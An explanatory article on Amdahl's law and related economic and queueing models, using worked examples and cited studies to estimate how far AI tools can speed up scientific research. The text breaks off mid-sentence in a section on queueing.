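# Amdahl's law and research: how far discovery speeds up when AI accelerates only some of the steps

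## What Amdahl's law says, and how it applies to research

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole process can get when only part of it speeds up. If a job takes ten hours and a new tool eliminates one of them, the job still takes nine. Once a tool is fast enough, the gain depends only on how much of the job it covers. Computer engineers have long used the law to predict how much faster a program will run on a machine with many processors. More recently, scientists, economists and forecasters have used it to estimate how much sooner discoveries will arrive if artificial intelligence (AI) systems read papers, write code and draft manuscripts many times faster than people do. Most of them conclude that the gain will be far smaller than the AI's speed suggests, because experiments, approvals, peer review and human judgment will still take about as long as they do now.

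### Amdahl's argument about computers

Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against the view that single computers had reached their limits and that real advances would come from linking many processors together. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping operations run one after another, so extra processors cannot divide the work. Amdahl thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. If housekeeping fell to 20% of the original work, a machine that did everything else in no time would be five times as fast as a sequential one. With the less likely cut to a third, it would be about seven times as fast. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel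 processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly the same amount.

His paper has no equations in it, as the editors who reprinted it in 2007 remarked. The formula that now carries his name is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that goes on the part to be accelerated, s is the speedup of that part, and S is the speedup of the whole. Speedup means old time divided by new time for the same result, so 2x means half the time. The derivation takes two lines. Call the old time 1. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, the accelerated part now takes f/s, and S is 1 divided by their sum. As s grows without limit, f/s shrinks to nothing and S approaches 1/(1 − f). That is the ceiling, the largest overall speedup possible if the accelerated part took no time whatever. It is 2x when f is 50%, 10x when f is 90% and 100x when f is 99%.

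### A 100-week project

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and AI then makes reading, coding and analysis, and writing ten times faster but leaves the other steps unchanged.

| Step | Before (weeks) | With AI (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 1 |
| Design | 10 | 10 |
| Coding and analysis | 20 | 2 |
| Experiments | 40 | 40 |
| Writing | 10 | 1 |
| Review | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 |

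Here f is 40% and s is 10, so the project runs 1.56x faster. An infinitely fast tool for the same steps would save only four more weeks, raising the speedup to its ceiling of 1.67x. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* gives an almost identical case, in which speeding up 40% of the work by 90x yields an overall speedup of about 1.65x.

Experiments now take nearly 63% of the project's time, up from 40%, which makes them the bottleneck, the step that most limits overall speed. Suppose the team then halves the time its experiments take. This saves 20 weeks, which would have been a speedup of 1.25x in the old 100-week project but is about 1.45x in the new 64-week one. The project then takes 44 weeks, and the two changes together give an overall speedup of about 2.3x.

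### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula adds up the time each step takes, so it assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends, but researchers often overlap steps. A team that writes its introduction while the experiments run doesn't finish any sooner by writing faster, so 1.56x overstates its speedup.

It also assumes that each step's share of the work stays fixed. Duraisamy concedes that the proportions could shift once AI crosses some threshold, which would make the speedup larger than the formula gives. For software, *Break Amdahl's Law!* in Dr. Dobb's lists ways to restructure a program so that less of it has to run in sequence. In the 100-week project, better design might show that half the planned experiments are unnecessary. The experimental step would then shrink from 40 weeks to 20, even though no single experiment ran any faster. Economists use the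 elasticity of substitution to measure how readily more of one input makes up for less of another, and Amdahl's formula in effect sets it to zero.

*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) notes that the formula also leaves out the time processors spend communicating, synchronising and fetching from memory. Amdahl himself estimated that, because of such overhead, two processors sharing one memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance. Checking an analysis that a machine wrote adds much the same kind of overhead to a researcher's work.

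Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size, and this assumption provoked the best-known reply to it. By the 1980s engineers were building machines with a thousand processors, which the law made look like a poor investment. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could write a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor. Denning (1988) explained in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that choosing 200 amounts to assuming that at least half a percent of any practical program is sequential.

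Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, then reported speedups of 1,016x to 1,021x on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. His three programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, and between 0.4% and 0.8% of their work was sequential. With those shares, Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110x to 200x. Gustafson explained that nobody outside academic research runs a fixed problem on ever larger machines. People who get a faster computer use a finer grid or more time steps until the run takes about as long as it did before. The parallel work grows with the problem, while program loading and other sequential work hardly grow at all. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how long the enlarged job would have taken on one processor. In the notation used above, the resulting speedup is (1 − f) + f × s, where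 f is now measured as a share of the running time on the fast machine.

The same reasoning gives a different result for the 100-week project. If the team keeps to its old schedule and spends the full 40 weeks on reading, coding, analysis and writing at ten times the old speed, it completes 400 old weeks' worth of that work, plus the usual 60 weeks of everything else. By the old methods this would have taken 460 weeks, so the scaled speedup is 4.6x. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misreading them. This example supports his argument. Amdahl and Gustafson were measuring different jobs, and Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6 for the larger one, with f = 400/460 and s = 10.

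Whether research gets the speedup Gustafson described depends on whether its slow steps grow with the size of the job. In his case, the sequential steps did not. Similarly, a larger literature review adds no lab work, but ten times as many hypotheses add weeks of it if each one needs a test.

### Four meanings of faster research

Much disagreement about how far AI speeds up science comes from using one phrase for four quantities, including labour time and elapsed time. Labour time is the hours that people spend working on a step. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of a project to its result, including any waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review per round. A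 tool that made reviewers ten times faster would save more than five hours per review in each round, but it might barely shorten the 17 weeks, because the manuscript spends most of that time waiting for attention. Predicting when a result will arrive therefore requires putting shares of elapsed time into Amdahl's formula. Using shares of labour time gives a different and usually more optimistic answer.

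A lab can also increase its output without making any single experiment faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once and ran 688 experiments in eight days, compared with an estimated half a day per experiment by hand. This is roughly a 40-fold gain in output, and they attribute such gains mainly to running experiments in parallel and around the clock. A chemist who needs the result of one reaction before choosing the next benefits much less.

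Faster progress, meaning the field learns important things sooner, is the fourth and by far the hardest to measure. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers. The study found that scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. Adopters may have been unusually productive to begin with, so the threefold figure is weak evidence of the tools' effect. The study is still a fair illustration of how output can rise without the field studying a wider range of topics.

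### Who applies the law to science

The biomedical scientist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, so even a 100x speedup there shortens the project by less than 5%. The slow steps are the 12 to 18 months between applying for a grant and receiving the money, the years spent recruiting human participants, the months spent breeding mice with the right genes, and the legal negotiations between universities over data and materials. Blekhman's example is a start-up named Capable, which announced that it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its system was AI for drug design. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman expects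 large gains from AI eventually, after universities, funders and journals reorganise. The essay compares this to office computing, which took more than a decade to produce measurable productivity gains.

Hebenstreit and colleagues use the same arithmetic and reach a more hopeful figure. They divide a project into time that technology can shorten and time that it can't. Their hypothetical biomedical project takes 36 months, with 24 months of thinking and 12 of laboratory work, three of which are fixed by biology. Doubling the speed of everything except those three months, which they consider achievable with current AI, cuts the project to 19.5 months, a 1.8x speedup. In their extreme case, thinking is 100x faster and the laboratory work that can be shortened is 25x faster. The project then takes 3.6 months, a 10x speedup, and the three fixed months grow from 8% of the total to 83%. If thinking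 is 100x faster but laboratory work doesn't speed up, the whole project is only about 3x faster. They asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the extreme factors, and seven thought the one for running experiments was too high. The panel is very small, but a larger one would very likely agree on that point.

The gap between a gain of under 5% and one of 10x comes entirely from f, the share of the work that AI speeds up. Blekhman counts two steps that today's AI already does well, while the extreme case of Hebenstreit and colleagues assumes that future AI and robots compress everything except three months of biology. Duraisamy varies f by field. Pure mathematics gets 90%, and therefore a ceiling of 10x, because checking a proof takes few resources. Commercial aviation gets perhaps 30%, or a ceiling of about 1.4x, because the work involving prototypes, regulators, factories and fleets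 remains. Duraisamy more or less admits that these shares are one researcher's guesses, and the ceilings are only as reliable as those guesses.

The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) makes the case with a historical example. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants producing uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. These are shares of cost, not time, so the comparison with Amdahl's law is only an analogy. The article accepts that AI has changed mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, where feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong.

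Economists have built the idea into models. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing and testing, and warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back overall productivity for a long time. They contrast this with the prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's formula, that 10x speedup is possible only if the steps AI can't speed up take at most a tenth of the original time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, finds Amodei's figure plausible and uses the law to explain why the progress would take 5 to 10 years rather than 5 to 10 months. In Liang's model, the sequential part is human judgment. Some fraction of the decisions in any task is new, and because the AI cannot guess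 what the person wants, someone has to specify it and check the result. Better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but a task twice as long still needs about twice the effort. Liang assumes that the AI learns nothing during a task, and considers this the assumption most likely to be wrong.

### The law and AI research

The sharpest disagreement is about AI research, where faster work could produce better AI, which would speed up the work further. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, estimated that people working without AI help or additional computing power would need well over a century to reach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It shortened this to a few years by assuming that AI would speed up research by 5x, then 25x, 250x and finally 2,000x. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speedups this large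 leave almost no room for a slow step. Under Amdahl's law, a 25x speedup is possible only if the steps that AI doesn't accelerate took up at most 4% of the original time, and for 2,000x the limit is 0.05%. The article predicts that the whole process will take longer than *AI 2027* forecast, because some activities are bound to be harder to automate than others.

Commenters then pointed out that the objection misread *AI 2027*, which defines its "superhuman AI researcher" as better than people at essentially every research activity, including whichever one would otherwise be the bottleneck. With such a system f is close to 100% by definition, so the objection no longer applies. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* withdrew it, but added that a milestone defined so broadly may take longer to reach. Two doubts remained, about how fast AI improves at messy tasks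 whose results are hard to check, and about whether such speedups are possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human experts.

Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* takes the opposing view that AI adds researchers as well as speed. It argues that AI agents remove the limit on the number of researchers, so many questions can advance in parallel even if no single one moves faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* estimates that fully automating AI research would speed up progress at least tenfold and probably about twentyfold. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected scarce computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck, but still thought progress could be 2 to 20 times faster.

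## Models of how far one kind of work can replace another

Economists usually model substitution between kinds of work using a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES function. This equation calculates output from the amounts of several inputs, and one adjustable number, the elasticity of substitution, sets how well the inputs replace each other. Amdahl's law is the special case in which that number is zero. Other values can give much larger speedups from the same time shares.

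### The speedup formula with substitution

Suppose research output R comes from two kinds of work, an amount x of the kind that AI accelerates and an amount z of the kind that it doesn't. The CES function is

R = [a x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a sets the relative importance of x, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If x becomes 1% cheaper relative to z, a researcher who wants as much output as possible raises the ratio of x to z by about σ percent. At σ = 0 the ratio never moves, like flour and eggs in a recipe. At σ = 2 it moves by 2%, so the cheap work starts to crowd out the expensive work.

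Now give the researcher a fixed number of hours, a share β of which went on x before AI arrived. AI makes x faster by a factor of g, and the researcher divides the hours afresh. In the best division, the hours on each kind of work are proportional to a weight, and speeding up x multiplies its weight by g^(σ−1). Output per hour is the sum of the weights raised to the power 1/(σ−1). The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive both results for an economy with many tasks. If the weights start at β and 1 − β, they add up to 1 and output per hour is 1. After the speedup, output per hour is

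U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U, the researcher uplift, is how many times as much a researcher produces with AI as without it. When σ = 0, the formula becomes 1/(β/g + 1 − β), which is Amdahl's law with β in place of f and g in place of s. When σ = 1, the exponent involves division by zero, but U approaches g^β as σ approaches 1. The results below are for AI that makes half the work ten times faster.

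| σ | Uplift | Share of hours now spent on the fast work | Uplift if the fast work took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82x | 9% | 2x |
| 0.5 | 2.31x | 24% | 4x |
| 1 | 3.16x | 50% | no limit |
| 2 | 5.5x | 91% | no limit |

The uplift is the harmonic mean of 10 and 1 at σ = 0, their geometric mean at σ = 1, and their ordinary average, 5.5, at σ = 2. Two people can agree that AI makes half of research ten times faster and still differ threefold about the result. Under Amdahl's law (σ = 0), AI would have to accelerate 91% of the work instead of half to reach 5.5x. σ matters just as much as time shares, which are the main subject of arguments about Amdahl's law in science. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names three determinants of how far AI accelerates a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength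 of bottlenecks, which correspond to β, g and σ.

The third column suggests how to tell which row applies. σ is below 1 if people spend a smaller share of their hours on a step after AI speeds it up, and above 1 if they spend a larger share. This works only once people have had time to reorganise, and a researcher who has just got a new coding tool may spend hours on it for other reasons.

The formula also assumes that people can spend the hours they save on other work. A biologist who finishes an analysis early can go back to the bench, but a specialist programmer in the same laboratory may be unable to help there. If no hours move, the 2.31x in the second row falls to 1.82x. If σ is also 0, the gain disappears, because the programmers finish sooner but the experimenters work at the same pace.

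### Weak links

When σ is below 1, every kind of work is essential. Even an infinite amount of one kind produces only a finite result, and economists call tasks with this property weak links. Jones and Tonetti trace the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and to a 2011 paper by Charles Jones that used weak links to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) applies the idea to research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, he notes, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

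Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought weak links into the economics of AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks, but the tasks remain complements (σ between them is below 1). Bottlenecks can then hold growth down for a long time, although growth can still explode if AI completely automates the production of both goods and ideas. Oddly, automation in the model makes labour more productive and capital less so, because displaced workers crowd onto the remaining tasks while the same stock of machines is spread over more tasks.

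Their model holds the productivity of people and machines at each task constant, while Jones and Tonetti let it change and fit the result to American data. In the Jones and Tonetti model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within any one task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, they set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how well machines replace workers. The mean in one survey of such studies is 0.3, and more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates should overstate σ between tasks, because they partly measure firms handing whole tasks over to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point out that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at its peak around 2000 to 3.0%. The top two rows of the table show the same pattern, in which an input's share shrinks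 as it becomes cheap.

This is decent evidence about the economy, but weak evidence about how well simulation replaces experiment or reading replaces talking to a colleague. Anyone who uses 0.3 for research is applying an estimate that was made for the economy.

### What infinite automation would be worth

Jones and Tonetti first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They then consider half of all labour tasks, which make up a third of GDP, as a stand-in for all cognitive work. Infinite productivity at these tasks would raise output by only 18% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5, and would more than triple output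 if it is 0.75. Nobody has measured σ for cognitive work well enough to rule out much of that range.

These gains are smaller than the uplift formula would give because Jones and Tonetti hold the quantities of all other work fixed. Their exponent is σ/(1−σ). If everything formerly spent on the automated third could move to the other two-thirds, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ), and the 18% gain would become about 79%. The second exponent is more accurate for one researcher with varied skills. The first may be more accurate for an economy for some years, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

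The long-run result is more pessimistic. Suppose machines can never do 5% of tasks, perhaps running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through the night. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, infinite productivity on the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

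### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

In their full model, automation can lead to more automation. Part of the economy's output goes into research, which produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Ideas also become harder to find as their stock grows, which counteracts this feedback.

Jones and Tonetti use historical data to set the speed of this loop. In American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti conclude that most growth came from giving machines more tasks, because improving machines at a fixed set of tasks soon runs into the weak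 links.

Jones and Tonetti run the model forward with two settings. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the other, machines in the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti consider these extremes and expect a mixture. In the slower case, the results look almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever, so present-day growth figures can't show which will happen.

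These results are sensitive to the model's inputs. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true automation rate was half what the tool reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The business result is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. Whether growth explodes depends on one number, which measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. Growth settles at a steady rate if this number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. The full model gives 0.95 for the business setting and 2.06 for the computer setting. To approximate the number, Jones and Tonetti multiply the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks by 1/(1−σ), add the rate at which people improve at their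 tasks, and divide the sum by the economy's initial growth rate. Changing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in this approximation, with everything else fixed, gives 1.3 for the business setting, which implies explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its figures have changed between drafts. Agrawal and colleagues cite a version in which output is 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but forecasts at least 30% by then because he expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps differ largely over whether weak links are a serious constraint. But Bayesian Investor's disagreement is partly about timing, and someone can accept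 every weak link in the model and still expect AI to remove most of them within a decade.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas come from the same output as everything else, so research automatically has the same weak links as the rest of the economy. This keeps the model manageable, but the simulations therefore contain no separate information about laboratories.

### A discovery process with four stages

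Agrawal and colleagues model research itself, dividing it into four stages. Their running example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. They multiply the chance that the team finds a question in a given period, the chance that it then finds a workable idea, the chance that a test of a proposed molecule succeeds, and the number of tests one scientist can run per period. The product is the expected number of successful designs per scientist.

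Suppose one test in a hundred succeeds and each scientist can run ten tests per period. A team then needs ten scientists to expect one success per period. If an AI model proposes better molecules and one test in ten succeeds, one scientist is enough, so output per scientist rises tenfold. A tenfold gain at any other stage has the same effect, however slow the rest are. This speedup is much larger than Amdahl's law allows, and larger than with σ = 1, where a tenfold gain on half the work yields 3.16x.

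The estimate is generous because Agrawal and colleagues set the size of the team by the amount of testing, so questions and ideas use no labour of their own. Output per scientist can also rise without faster discovery. In the example, ten people ran a hundred tests in one period, and now one person runs ten tests in one period, so the molecule arrives no earlier. Agrawal and colleagues warn about bottlenecks, but they base the warnings on their survey of individual sciences, and the equation itself has no upper limit.

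They support their case for human judgment with a specific example. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied which features of defendants' faces predict whether judges jail them before trial. An algorithm altered mug shots to raise the predicted chance of release, and people who compared the pairs noticed that the altered faces were better groomed and fuller. The algorithm found a pattern that a person looking through thousands of photographs would probably have missed, and people turned it into a testable hypothesis.

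Oettl, one of the three authors, uses the four stages in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) to explain why software has moved faster than drugs or computer chips. In software the test is also digital, so an AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without physical work. In drug discovery, it has to wait for a laboratory at the last stage of every cycle. On this account, the share of the work that AI accelerates depends heavily on whether the test requires physical materials.

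### The novelty bottleneck

Liang instead attributes the bottleneck to decisions that the AI can't guess. In Liang's model, human effort on a task has four parts: saying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors, and breaking the job into pieces. Each grows in proportion to the number of decisions in the task. The share of decisions that are new to the AI corresponds to 1 − f in Amdahl's formula. If a tenth of scientific work is new in this sense and AI makes the rest instantaneous, the maximum speedup is 10x, which is how Liang arrives at Amodei's figure. The one-tenth is an assumption chosen for illustration.

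Liang's simulations show how far below such a ceiling results can fall. In a task with 5,000 decisions, 30% of them new, a person using an ordinary AI agent spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one new decision. A better agent, which makes fewer mistakes and catches four-fifths of the ones it makes, cuts this to 0.36. If the agent could guess 99% of what the person wants, the figure would be 0.06. Liang chose the inputs, so the simulations illustrate the model but do not test it.

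The errors matter because they compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, and at 95% per step it almost never does. So someone has to check its work at intervals, and longer jobs need more checks.

Working in teams doesn't remove the limit. Liang supposes that AI multiplies each person's output tenfold and that this output must be integrated with everyone else's. The best team size for a large project then falls from 100 people to 18, and the project finishes about 1.8x sooner. Most of the tenfold gain goes toward reducing the team size, because a larger team would create too much integration work.

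Liang admits that the proportional growth of effort is close to an assumption, and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The bolder claim is that human effort either keeps growing in proportion to the task's length or, once the AI needs no guidance or checking, stops growing altogether, with no intermediate case. Liang considers this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. One good instruction can settle hundreds of smaller decisions, so effort could grow more slowly than length in a well-organised task. Human checking need not grow either where a computer can verify the result, as with a formal proof.

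Some goals need almost no guidance once stated. Liang places protein-structure prediction and chip-layout optimisation in this group. Other goals look complete but need more guidance later. Someone might ask an AI to build an app that earns $100,000 a year, and add requirements only when it proposes one that is legally doubtful or will collapse after six months. Each added requirement is another decision the person has to make. Much research resembles the app, because scientists often learn what results they find interesting by seeing a dull one.

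### Can cheap work stand in for scarce work?

Each of these ceilings depends on how much slow work a result needs. The share of time researchers spent on each step is a poor guide, because it reflects choices they made when reading, coding and computing were expensive. A laboratory may have run forty weeks of experiments only because the calculations that could have replaced some of them were more expensive.

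The 100-week project from the opening example shows how much substitution can matter. With AI it takes 64 weeks, and its ceiling under Amdahl's law is 1.67x. Suppose the team now runs extra simulations that would have taken 80 weeks at the old speed but take eight at the new one, and learns enough to drop three-quarters of its experiments, saving 30 weeks. The project then takes 42 weeks, a speedup of about 2.4x, well above the 1.67x ceiling. Under the old methods, the team would have spent 80 weeks to save 30. No sensible team would have done that, so records of past projects would contain no evidence that it was possible.

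In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task such as testing whether a material absorbs a gas can have several procedures. They treat a new procedure as a productivity gain within the task, where substitution is perfect. Weak links arise between tasks, which are poor substitutes for each other. Whether simulation and experiment count as one task or two therefore depends partly on how finely an economist divides the work. A finer division gives a lower σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, only if the resulting tasks really can't replace each other.

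Replacement works best when a problem has a space of possibilities too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Agrawal and colleagues take these conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The search for stable crystal structures meets all three. The AI system GNoME predicted the stability of more than two million candidate crystals and picked out 380,000 as stable, so researchers could skip computationally intensive physics calculations on the rest. These predictions replaced other computation, but someone still has to make the crystals.

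Replacing a scarce method with a more plentiful one works less well when the plentiful method misses something the scarce one would catch. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to train a model that screens metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals built from metal ions and organic molecules, for their ability to capture carbon dioxide from air. Critics told the *Financial Times* that the candidates had problems binding carbon dioxide, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had never set out to identify materials conclusively, only to try more sophisticated techniques and find new questions. Both may be right, but if a simulation gets the chemistry of binding wrong, running more simulations won't correct the error.

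Evidence on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, suggests the same. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions. They also cite Kim (2025), who found that such tools speed up work where data are plentiful but may not solve the problem of exploring areas where data are sparse. Hiring more people for the slow step is roughly what an elasticity below 1 would produce, although a laboratory that was growing for other reasons would hire too.

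Even if simulation in the 100-week project took no time and were almost perfect, the team might still need one five-week experiment to confirm the answer. With ten weeks of design and ten of review, the project would then take at least 25 weeks, which limits the speedup to 4x. The first experiments are easy to replace, but the last one may be impossible to replace, in which case σ starts high and falls to zero. A CES function can't represent this because its σ is constant. It describes modest changes in speed fairly well, but the "no limit" entries in the table are reliable only if the last experiment is as easy to replace as the first. Economists have tried to estimate σ directly for machine learning, where the scarce input is often computing power for experiments, but their results conflict.

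## Models of overlap, queues and repeated attempts

Amdahl's formula and the CES function are both based on hours of work. The date of a discovery also depends on which steps run side by side, how long work waits for someone's attention, and how many attempts fail before one succeeds. When steps overlap, speeding one up usually saves less time, and when work has to queue, it can even delay the discovery. Reducing the number of failed attempts can produce speedups well above Amdahl's ceiling.

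### Overlapping steps

When steps overlap, the finish date depends only on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, which project managers call the critical path. In the 100-week project, suppose the team does its coding, analysis and drafting while the experiments run. The longest chain is then ten weeks of reading, ten of design, forty of experiments and ten of review, so the project takes 70 weeks. AI that reads, codes and writes ten times faster removes 36 weeks of work, but only the nine weeks saved on reading shorten the project. It now takes 61 weeks, a speedup of 1.15x, compared with 1.56x from the simple formula. Instant reading would raise the speedup only to 1.17x.

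The team gained more by reorganising than by using AI, since the overlap alone cut the project from 100 weeks to 70. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, makes the same point about computer chips, whose designers now use AI to write the code that describes a circuit. Testing one part of a design while another is still being written can bring the finish forward even if nobody does less work. Wang also works through the simple Amdahl case, in which writing the code takes 20% of the time and AI does it 20x faster. The whole job then runs 1.235x faster, and the limit is 1.25x however fast AI writes the code. In a real project the gain may be zero, because the code may already have been ready before a reviewer or testing tool was free.

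Wang then examines how the bottleneck shifts. Suppose a change to a chip design takes 100 units of time, with 20 for writing code, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checking that the design still works. The 20x faster code writer cuts the total to 81 units, and checking now takes 86% of it. If the engineers can show that the change affects only a quarter of the checks, they can reuse the old results for the rest. Even with four units of extra record-keeping, the total falls to 32.5 units, a 3.08x speedup over the original. If the change affects every check, the record-keeping saves nothing and the total is 85 units. The large gain therefore depends on the engineers knowing which checks they can safely skip.

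For a complete chip, including manufacture and testing, Wang supposes that AI makes design 4x faster, verification 2x and the physical checks 1.25x, and barely changes fabrication. The whole project then runs 1.47x faster. With design at 8x, verification at 4x and modest gains elsewhere, it runs 2x faster. Wang invented these inputs to show how the answer depends on them, not to forecast the chip industry. Fabrication is a real constraint, however. In 2021 an industry association put the average time at about 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

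Shortening the longest chain helps only until another chain becomes the longest. The same limit applies to processors, because the clock cycle must be long enough for the slowest signal to travel its path (*CHIA*, 2026). *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) describes an automated design loop that nearly halved a processor's longest path by switching off two features. The resulting design had many paths of about the same length, so shortening any one of them would have brought no meaningful gain. The loop's next successful version did get the longest path below that of the original processor. In a laboratory, if experiments take 40 weeks and a safety approval running alongside them takes 38, halving the time for experiments brings the result forward by only two weeks.

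Dividing the work among more people also finishes it sooner, up to a point. In Liang's model, a job with four times as many decisions takes about twice as long if each job has a team of the best size, although total human effort grows fourfold. The model covers only thinking, and Liang notes that wet-lab experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval add their own delays.

### Waiting for a reviewer

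A step can also take longer because too much work reaches it. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who might be a journal referee, a senior programmer or a technician running the only suitable instrument. If the reviewer can handle μ (mu) items a week and λ (lambda) items arrive in an average week, each item spends an average of

W = 1/(μ − λ)

weeks between arriving and leaving, including the time the reviewer spends on it. The results below are for a reviewer who can handle ten items a week.

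| Items arriving per week | Average time to get through |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |
| 10 or more | grows without limit |

Items wait even when the reviewer has time to spare overall, because they arrive unevenly and idle hours in a quiet week can't be saved for a busy one. The formula assumes that items arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that nobody withdraws one. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short jobs are the most common and a few are very long, and that the queue has run long enough to settle. In practice, submissions bunch up around deadlines, which makes waits longer. Reviewers may also hurry when the pile grows, which shortens waits but makes the reviews worse.

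Suppose a group's researchers take a week to draft each report and send this reviewer eight reports a week. A report takes 1.5 weeks from first draft to approval. AI then halves the drafting time, and Amdahl's law predicts a speedup of 1.5x. But the researchers use some of the time they save to write more, so the reviewer now receives 9.5 reports a week. Drafting takes half a week and review takes two, so each report takes 2.5 weeks, a week longer than before. The group completes 19% more reports, so whether it is better off depends on whether it needs more results or earlier ones. At 12 reports a week, the backlog would grow by about two reports every week, and after a year a new report would wait about ten weeks.

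The same formula can also predict a larger speedup from AI than Amdahl's law does. If a tool helps the reviewer handle 11.5 reports a week instead of ten, the average time in review drops from two weeks back to half a week. A 15% improvement in the reviewer's pace makes review four times as fast because nearly all of the two weeks was waiting. Anyone who takes a step's elapsed time from past records and treats it as fixed will miss this effect.

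Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general model that lets handling times follow any pattern. The average wait before anyone starts on an item is the product of

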